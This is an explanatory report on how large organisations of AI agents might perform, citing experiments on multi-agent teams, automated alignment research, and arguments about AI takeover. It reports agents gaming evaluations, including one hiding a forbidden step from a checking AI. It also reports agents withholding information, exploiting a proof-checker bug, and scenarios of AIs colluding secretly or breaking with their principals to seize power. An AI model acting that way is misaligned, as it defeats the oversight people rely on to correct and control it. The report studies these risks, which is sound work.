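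Diverse groups do not always outperform groups of the most able members, though. Hong and Page proved their result for a particular class of search problems, as *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a test in which the prediction held when human volunteers guessed the number of marbles in a jar but failed on an abstract statistical problem. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), copies of the best AI model also beat a mixed group, although discussion among three copies of a model did not make their estimates more accurate than pooling their separate answers.

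Shared mistakes are a related problem. When several people estimate the same quantity, their errors partly cancel, but only if they make different errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that n equally good ones are worth:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two estimators' errors. With r at 0.1, a thousand estimates are worth about ten independent ones. With r at 0.5 they are worth about two, and with identical errors only one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for AI agents and reports that, with small models, two different agents could match sixteen identical ones.

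Using models from different companies may not prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

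For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so the group's weakness was in recognising it. If someone could check each answer easily, a group that was usually wrong could still be very useful. This helps explain why large groups of agents suit mathematics, where a proof checker can reject every failed attempt and one success is enough. A company choosing a strategy has no such checker, and if its managers are all copies of one another, they may approve the same bad plan.

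Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to add variety. Developers can increase the randomness in a model's answers, tell different copies to reason from different points of view, or use models with different training data and designs. The first two work with copies of one model, but a copy that plays the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge as the copy it criticises.

Each solution gives up some of the advantages of copying. If the AIs come from different developers, they can't easily share what they learn, and there is less reason to expect them to have the same goals. Constant communication can also make a varied group more uniform. *The Interaction Tax* describes a 2026 experiment in which a mixed team found an unusually good solution only because its members worked without seeing one another's attempts. A well-run group of AIs might therefore keep some of its members apart,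 just as separate laboratories in science work on the same question.

### Could one AI plan everything?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper may know of a half-empty lorry, surplus stock or a customer's favourite flavour of ice cream. Much of this knowledge changes daily, and some is hard to put into words, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

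Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) claim in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens both halves of this argument. Sensors, sales records and machine learning turn more local knowledge into data that headquarters can collect. AI can also analyse far more of that data than a human planner could.

They use a model in which a headquarters and N local managers each decide how much effort to put into the business. In slightly simplified notation, central ownership is certain to produce more if:

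m > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

- K is the number of local businesses that headquarters can keep track of.
- m is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters coordinates the businesses.
- a is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters.

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and *a* = 0.2. If headquarters can track only 20 of them, coordination has to make effort about six times as productive before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, a productivity gain of just over 20% is enough.

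Without such a gain, local ownership does better in the model when managers cannot pass on what they know, because a manager who owns the café has more reason to learn what the neighbours like to eat. An AI that shared the company's goals would make the effort without that incentive, so for AIs the case for local control would depend more on where the information is.

Retail companies began using computers to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that connect growing concentration with spending on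 information technology. But these trends have other causes too, and they concern companies that still employ people.

Some knowledge will remain local. The AI that misread a jammed microscope motor lacked the one fact it needed, despite having plenty of data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that rare situations leave few records to learn from, and that some decisions cannot wait for a distant planner. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to make some choices itself. AIs would also make the economy harder to plan, because each could react to the plan in ways the planner had not foreseen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves, and predict much more centralisation overall.

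Genewein and colleagues consider both central direction and markets plausible for groups of AGIs, and think different forms of organisation may suit different situations. A central AI could gather information from the whole group and issue one plan. In a market, agents would bid for work and resources, and they would learn from prices what was scarce without anyone needing to understand the whole system.

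A market also shows when a plan has failed. Patel, again following Branwen, argues that even a brilliantly run company needs profits and losses to check whether its internal plans match reality. Shah similarly told Dai that if one company owned everything, its divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so it would be harder to tell which were badly run. Dai replied that each division could keep separate accounts, but conceded that it might be hard to judge a loss-making division's value to the others.

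Patel expects the principal–agent problem between shareholders and chief executives to get worse, because an AI chief executive would know everything about the company while shareholders would know roughly what they know now. AI copies that cooperated perfectly could therefore make the company more efficient but also harder for its owners to control.

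## How do teams of AI agents perform in tests?

The case for organisations of AIs rests mostly on reasoning about what copies of an AI could do. Researchers have begun to test parts of it by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Using a team nearly doubled the success rate on some tasks and cut it by more than two thirds on others.

### Which tasks suit a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared lone agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget as a lone agent, so its members had to share what one agent could otherwise spend alone. They tried four ways of organising a team:

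- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralised: all the agents discuss the task over several rounds until they agree.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the others, who can also talk to one another.

The table gives average success rates.

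| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Small differences in the software and command-line rows could be due to chance, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of those tasks. The differences in finance and Minecraft are too large to be noise.

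Financial analysis splits easily into parts. When a lone agent had to assess a merger, it searched the news, looked briefly at company filings and moved between sources without covering enough of them. In a centralised team, one agent read the regulatory news, another read the filings, and a third studied the effect on the companies' operations. Each could start without the others' results. If each part took 20 minutes and combining them took five, a lone agent would need 65 minutes and the team would need 25.

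In Minecraft, each crafting step depends on earlier ones. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages to each other used up budget that a lone agent would have spent on the task.

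Unlike a lone agent, a team can also lose information when one agent hands work to the next. If each handover includes everything the next agent needs 95% of the time, all ten handovers in a job will be complete only about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues rated the finance and Minecraft tasks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in results seems to come from how the work can be divided.

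They also found that teams rarely helped when a lone agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. For the software and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. Exceptions include office tasks, where lone agents scored 63% and teams still did slightly better. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

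### How mistakes spread

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on the agents' working records. They do not count wrong answers. Across all six sets of tasks, independent teams failed 63% of the time, centralised teams 54% and lone agents 53%, so independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as lone agents.

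Independent teams did worst because nobody compared the members' answers, so one agent's mistake went straight into the final result. In centralised teams, a lead agent could catch some mistakes. Lone agents left out something they had already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. More communication did not always bring further improvement. Hybrid teams, which had the most elaborate rules, had a coordination failure, such as a misread message or a dispute over who should do what, in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralised teams.

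These independent teams were a weak version of the idea because they did not vote on answers, and no program checked their answers the way a proof checker does in mathematics.

### Why larger teams stall

Most of these teams had four members or fewer. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns that teams took and calculated that a team of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with about seven for a single agent. On a fixed computing budget, that would leave very little computing for each turn.

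In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to eight agents that all ran the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each read the entire conversation before adding to it. With large models, accuracy usually rose to a peak and then fell as the team grew. One model scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. With small models, larger teams were less accurate.

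This is weak evidence about the best size for a team. Each subject had only 17 questions, and each team answered them three times, so the drop from four agents to eight was only four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024.

The finding about cost is more reliable because it follows from the design. If n agents each send three messages, they send M = 3n messages in total. The author of each message must first read all the earlier ones, which adds up to M(M − 1)/2 readings. Doubling the team therefore roughly quadruples the reading. If each agent instead read at most ten earlier messages per turn, doubling a large team would only double it:

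| Agents | Readings if everyone reads everything | Readings with a limit of ten per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 276 | 185 |
| 32 | 4,560 | 905 |
| 128 | 73,536 | 3,785 |

Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew when Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that teams of every size had the same amount of text to read. The fall therefore seems to come from agents having to sort through more of what others have said, rather than from the length of the text alone.

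### A shared store of messages

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system built so that no agent has to read every message. Agents publish their results in a shared store, citing any earlier messages they used, and never write to one another directly. An agent that needs information searches the store, receives a limited number of results, and can follow their citations to other messages.

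The search engine ranks messages by how well they match the query and how often later messages have cited them. Citations lose weight over time, so a result drops in the ranking when agents stop citing it. When the search engine ignored citations, the accuracy of teams of eight agents on web research fell from 60% to 41%, which was no better than when it showed the matching messages in random order.

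Qi and colleagues tested the system with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Going from one agent to 16 raised accuracy on web research from 38% to 65% and on mathematical proofs from 24% to 56%. The proof score then levelled off just below 60%. When the task was to find contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals, the score rose with every doubling of the team, from 4% with one agent to 29% with 16 and 51% with 128. Teams in which every agent read all the others' output never scored above 7%.

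That last comparison probably makes large teams look better than they are. Qi and colleagues designed the task to reward combining information from many agents. They also did not penalise false alarms, so a larger team could raise its score partly by reporting more pairs of passages.

Qi and colleagues' teams also used more computing as they grew, so the experiment tested whether more agents with more computing get better results. The earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues tested whether to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents. Qi and colleagues did not give a lone agent as much computing as a large team used, so their results cannot show that the team was the best way to use it.

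They did separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of having more agents. On web research, four agents scored 38% when they worked separately, 47% when each could look up only its own stored notes, and 55% with a shared store. About half of the 17-point improvement therefore came from reading one another's work. On software repairs, four agents solved 68% of the problems when they worked separately and 80% with a shared store, so sharing can help even on tasks where success rates are well above 45%.

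The agents also divided up the work without being told to. In web research, 9% of correct answers from teams of two depended on a key document that the agent giving the answer had never opened, compared with 24% for teams of eight.

### Coordinators and bottlenecks

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) put a coordinator in charge instead. Their paper's title, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, refers to a book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

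In the first test, teams of 1 to 32 agents built web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members and then rose, while the team's total rose throughout. Eight is not necessarily the best size, because tokens per agent measure computing use rather than the quality of the application, and an agent that contributed very little would also use few tokens.

Wu and colleagues then tested a team in which a coordinator split up the job and the specialists mostly dealt with the coordinator. On five applications, the team completed an average of 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an established multi-agent system, but it used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code, working as a single agent, the team completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. The team used about the same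 number of tokens and took a third longer. A lead this small could be luck, since the test covered only five applications.

A coordinator, like a manager in a company, saves the other agents from having to deal with everyone else. But it has to handle all their results, so its workload grows with the team. With a shared store, no single agent has to handle all the results.

A coordinator can also make the whole team fail. Qi and colleagues made agents drop out at random. When each agent missed one step in five, a system that sent everything through a coordinator lost more than half its score. ScaleMAS kept working, though less well, even when agents missed four steps in five. At that rate, eight agents solved 22% of the proof problems, compared with 2% for one agent. An organisation of thousands of AIs would nearly always have some members out of action, so it would need to be able to work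 without them.

### Do the agents cooperate?

Even a good method for sharing information helps only if agents use it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight language models in which agents lost nothing by helping the group. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

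To distinguish agents that could not do the job from agents that did not cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication at a time. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled with the task.

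These agents had the same instructions and still failed to act as a group, which counts against the theory that copies of one AI would cooperate smoothly because they share a goal. The failure may be easy to fix, since small changes helped a great deal, but it shows that telling agents to pursue a common goal is not always enough. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports similar trouble with coding agents, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

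### Research by tournament

Research is a harder test of teamwork, because the team has to decide which ideas deserve more effort. Google's Co-Scientist, the system that suggested treatments for liver scarring, decides with a tournament. One agent proposes hypotheses and another criticises them. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs, staging longer debates between the strongest ones. The winner of each match takes rating points from the loser, as in chess.

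Every new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. Under the usual chess rating formula, a hypothesis with 1,400 points should beat a new one about three times in four. Other agents combine and improve the leading hypotheses, and summarise common criticisms for the next round. The tournament lets the system devote more computing power to its most promising ideas without waiting for laboratory results.

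Google's researchers found that the ratings rose as the system worked longer. This is weak evidence of better science, because an AI judged the matches. They also tried the method on hard science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were more often correct. That is reassuring, but answers to such questions are easier to judge than untested research ideas.

### Research with a measurable goal

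Researchers at Anthropic chose goals that a program could measure, which avoided the problem of judging ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

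Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. A second AI checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program measured the result. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum so that each could build on the others' work.

Each new method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour, averaged over three to five tests. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. This discouraged agents from doing well on one test at the expense of another. The leading method for each behaviour also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

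For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and spent up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea improved the results on every test without damaging the model's general abilities. Starting the agents with a human idea did not help them.

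The agents had two large advantages. They could see their results and try again, while the people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it. The winning method was also the best of about 150, and the top result among many uncertain measurements is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as the outcome of a fair contest.

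This could be useful partly because the agents cost little to run. Each cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips used for training. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those results. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the test, or hid a forbidden step from the AI that checked their code. The rate was low in an experiment with strict rules and close monitoring, but a large organisation of agents would produce far more work to check.

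### Judging ideas that nobody can measure

Many research questions have no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

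They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed with 60%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

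The researchers' judgements are also an unreliable standard. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model did little thinking and could not search the web. More effort might improve both the researchers' and the model's judgements.

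If an AI judges research proposals poorly, a tournament may not help. If it picked the better idea 60% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority verdict of 101 matches would be right about 98% of the time. But a judge that prefers fashionable methods will make the same mistake in every match, and copies of it will probably agree. The team would then become very confident without becoming more accurate.

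*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of this danger in research on making AI safe. Some of the tasks are so hard to check that people and agents could miss the same errors and might then trust an unsafe system. This could happen even if a solution exists and the AI is not trying to sabotage the work.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI judged them by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

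The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of ability. None of the six models in the November test met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any system in which AIs choose among AI-written ideas. Epoch AI is a small organisation with its own way of working, and it tested the models on only 11 tasks. But its staff know their field well enough to notice faults that an automatic test would miss.

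### How far do the results apply to AGI?

The difference between tasks that split into separate parts and tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones should apply to AGIs too, because no agent, however capable, can use a result that does not exist yet.

The heavy losses in Minecraft are less likely to carry over, because they happened when the design forced several agents to share a job that one could do in three steps. A competent AI manager could give the whole job to one agent, as an experienced human manager would have done with one person. Kim and colleagues could already predict the best structure in 87% of the cases they had held out of their analysis. A group that chose its structure case by case should seldom do much worse than its best member.

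It is harder to say whether teams of AGIs would do much better than one AGI. The tests mostly used tasks small enough for one agent to attempt, and teamwork helps less on those tasks as individual agents improve. Running a company or developing a drug would require a team because it involves far more information than one agent could hold in mind, but none of these tests came close to work on that scale. The largest controlled test had 128 agents. OpenAI's effort on the fluid equations used far more, but people helped to coordinate them.

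The agents in these tests also lacked some of the advantages that AGIs might have. They communicated in text and did not merge what they had learned into a common model. Qi and colleagues suggest training agents to use the shared store, but have not yet tried it. Their results already show that limiting how much agents read and ranking messages better can keep a team improving when it would otherwise stop. The failures of today's teams are therefore weak evidence that group size has a permanent limit.

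Poor judgement could be a more lasting problem. An AGI as capable as a typical person might not recognise a good research proposal, and running more copies of it would not add the missing expertise. Epoch AI's top score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, which suggests that individual models may improve quickly at some work of this kind. On TASTE, however, models with strong general abilities still judged proposals little better than chance.

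Most of the experiments also finished within two days, and the longest runs by Chen and colleagues lasted only a week. A company has to keep its members working towards the same goal for years, even as their tasks, knowledge and sometimes aims diverge. No controlled test has yet measured how well a large group of agents would do that.

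## Could human institutions keep up with organised groups of AIs?

A company, research field or government facing organised AIs would seldom have to rely on unaided people. Its people could use AI too, and rival groups of AIs might compete with the first. In markets, science and struggles for power, the outcome depends heavily on whether the organised AIs face unaided people, people using AI, or rival AIs.

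### Competing for customers

People working without AI would soon lose to an organisation of AIs in any business that runs on computers, because AIs are cheap to copy and can work around the clock. People who use the same AI would be harder to outcompete. The main argument for leaving people out is speed. Suppose AIs can design a product in an hour, but a manager takes another seven hours to approve it. A company that lets its AIs approve their own work will deliver eight times as fast. If better AI then cuts the design time to six minutes, that company will deliver 71 times as fast as one that still waits for the manager.

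The wait would be worthwhile if the manager improved the design. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated review of experiments, found that people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments.

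Whether adding a person to an AI improves the result depends largely on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier review of 106 experiments. When the person was better, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Radiologists, for example, gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and treated those predictions as independent of their own reading of the scan. Most of the systems in the review were much weaker than today's. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, adding a person should make the result worse more often.

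People may contribute more when they can discuss a problem with the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and they improved even on problems that the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, people who only received advice gained nothing on the problems that the AI got wrong. Skill at working with AI overlapped only partly with skill at working alone, so companies might do better by choosing different people for work with AI. However, these gains are relative to people working without AI, and a company deciding whether to keep its staff needs to compare people using AI with AI alone.

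A business also needs someone to own property, sign contracts and answer for mistakes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that AIs have no legal identity that would let them hold money, and proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", in which AIs could control the resources. Until the law allows something like this, an automated business needs human owners. Some customers will pay for a human doctor or lawyer they trust, and people know things about what others want that nobody has written down.

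These advantages protect human ownership better than human jobs. A company could keep three directors to sign documents and let AIs do everything else. Officially, people would be using AI, but the company would have almost none of the slow human steps. It would also compete with other companies built the same way. If they all had similar AI, prices would fall, and much of the benefit would go to customers and to the owners of scarce things such as chips and land.

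### Competing for discoveries

In research, AIs compete with everything a field has already worked out. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compared methods that AI agents designed for six machine-learning tasks with the best methods people had developed. Only 10 of the 72 combinations of agent, task and reading material matched or beat the best human methods, and eight of those were on one task, recognising the emotions in short comments. No agent matched the best human methods on more than two tasks.

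In Anthropic's experiment on correcting bad behaviour in small models, agents beat the researchers' best ideas, which seems to conflict with this. But those researchers had only a few hours for each idea. The best method in an established field may come from years of trial and error by many groups, so it is much harder to beat than what a few experts produce in a day.

People using AI have done better than either experiment might suggest. People helped direct OpenAI's agents in their work on the fluid equations, and two people who used AI heavily produced the harder result that followed. So far, the most famous results of 2026 are better evidence that people with AI can outpace people without it than that AIs no longer need people. That could change quickly if AIs became good at choosing questions, which is still one of their weaker skills.

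Falling behind in science also matters less when everyone publishes. A human team can build on an AI group's proof the day after it appears, if they can understand it. A group that kept its discoveries secret could still use everyone else's work, and might gain enough of a lead to threaten governments.

### Could one project get far enough ahead to take over?

A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough to let its holder dominate the world. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, which refers readers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, adds that how strong the position must be depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The holder might also be too cautious or too ethical to use the advantage.

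Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such an advantage could arise gradually, though many people expect it would require a sudden leap by one project. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

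He reasoned that a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough for conquest at several points in the past 300 years. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910, equivalent to a lead of about 400 points on the rating scale chess players use. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as 30 years, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. Technology projects sometimes have leads of that length. Secrets might not leak much faster than they do now, because spying still depends partly on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

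The historical comparison is rough, and Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, would probably agree. Even a whole country sent back in time would have had to import oil and rubber from the places it was trying to conquer.

A few months later he found a more serious problem, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose that the world makes 100 important discoveries a year, and that conquest requires a 30-year lead, or 3,000 discoveries that nobody else has. A project that is three years ahead has 300. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, its rivals could make 300 discoveries in less than four months, so the project loses most of its lead in time even if none of its ideas leak, and it still needs a lead of 3,000 discoveries to dominate.

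How soon it gets there depends on how much of the world's progress it makes and keeps to itself. The table continues the example, assuming that no secrets leak and nobody else makes the same discoveries.

| Project's share of all new discoveries | Time to reach 3,000 if progress is 10 times faster | If progress is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
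| 30% | 9 years | 11 months |

Kokotajlo said his original argument was wrong, but still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. In this example, that is plausible if progress becomes 100 times faster but doubtful if only ten times faster.

Christiano doubted that a company could get a share that large, because a project has to pay for chips, energy and other companies' technology. If it refuses to sell its inventions, rivals that do sell theirs will have more money to grow. Kokotajlo replied that investors can support a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind. Christiano also argued that if AI became central to the economy, a project with more computing power than all its rivals combined would account for a large part of the world's spending,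 and would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

He accepted, though, that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo pictured a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war. In his scenario, the company's own AIs would probably have gained control of it first.

If the leading project were a coalition of states, police, armies and ministries would already be part of it. Other countries might lose to it, but AIs would not have defeated human institutions unless the project's AIs stopped serving the people in charge.

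### Would the AIs act as one?

AIs might not all be on the same side, although talk of "the AIs" taking over can suggest that they would be. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems breaking with the people they serve and joining a new coalition, much as officers might join a coup. This would require many AIs to prefer the coalition to their existing arrangements.

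Human institutions might struggle to keep up with organised groups of AIs. Copies of an AI can easily share information and reach agreements, and any harmful goal that training gave to one copy would be present in the others. A few developers could supply most of the world's AI, so millions of systems in different offices might have nearly the same motives. Even AIs with different goals could have reason to cooperate if they expected to gain more by dividing power among themselves than by leaving it with people.

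A conspiracy among AIs can be much more likely to stay secret if the AIs are similar. Suppose 500 AIs know about a conspiracy, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is less than 1%. If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 99%. Real copies of an AI would fall somewhere in between, because each has its own instructions and experience.

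Those instructions could divide them. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told the flight should go to Copenhagen. Each might be unsure what the other wanted, so they would hedge and protect themselves as people do. If different companies or countries owned the copies, the differences would be much larger, and the owners would have good reason to set their AIs against a rival's.

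Some AIs might also do better by siding with people. An AI that wants something modest, such as continued operation or resources for a project, could get it from a government that controls chips and electricity. Exposing a plot by other AIs would be a good way to earn that government's trust. Drexler has argued that people shouldn't assume by default that advanced AIs will collude. The more the systems differ in their training, information and tasks, the harder it should be for them all to agree on a plan and trust one another to follow it.

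Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference that gives some support to both sides. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but several agents, without being told to, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers thought they could have contained the cheating if these whistleblowers had been able to punish it or call for human help. Cheating on proofs is very different from seizing power, but some agents did oppose the cheating, and they needed an institution that would respond to their warnings.

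An AI that planned to betray people would cooperate with them for as long as it needed to, so good behaviour while it depends on people is only weak evidence of how it would behave later. Ten AIs from ten companies offer little protection if similar training has given them all the same fault. A war between rival groups of AIs could also go badly for the people caught in it.

### What people still control

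Advanced AI runs on chips made in very complicated factories. The chips sit in large buildings and need cooling, repairs and a great deal of power. People own the buildings and run nearly everything that supplies them. A government can refuse a building permit, cut off electricity, freeze a bank account or send in the police. AIs that could not supply their own chips, power and repairs would be taking an enormous risk by fighting the people who provide them. Automated industry could end this dependence, but even on optimistic estimates it would take several years to grow large.

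Control over data centres and their electricity supply is less useful when no single government has all of it. A government can shut down a data centre on its own territory, but it needs other countries' help to shut down one abroad. Officials also have to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and be willing to accept the downsides of acting.

California's officials did all three in November 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of Waymo's driverless cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Earlier restrictions had not kept the cars out of construction zones, so the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from freeways. It did this by changing the company's permit (Potter,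 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, although the order applied only in California. The ban will last until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

One state agency could therefore restrict a leading AI company within days and affect its business across the country. But conditions favoured the agency. The mistakes happened on public roads, one of them in front of the police and on video. Passengers could use other cars or slower roads, and Waymo needed the agency's approval to return to the freeways.

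The other case began when Anthropic opposed the use of its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed it to exclude Anthropic's products. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this label before. Anthropic sued in two federal courts.

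The courts reached different results. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and an unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. In August, a judge in California had ruled against the government in the parallel case, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it. Both rulings could stand because, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, the Pentagon had issued two labels under different laws.

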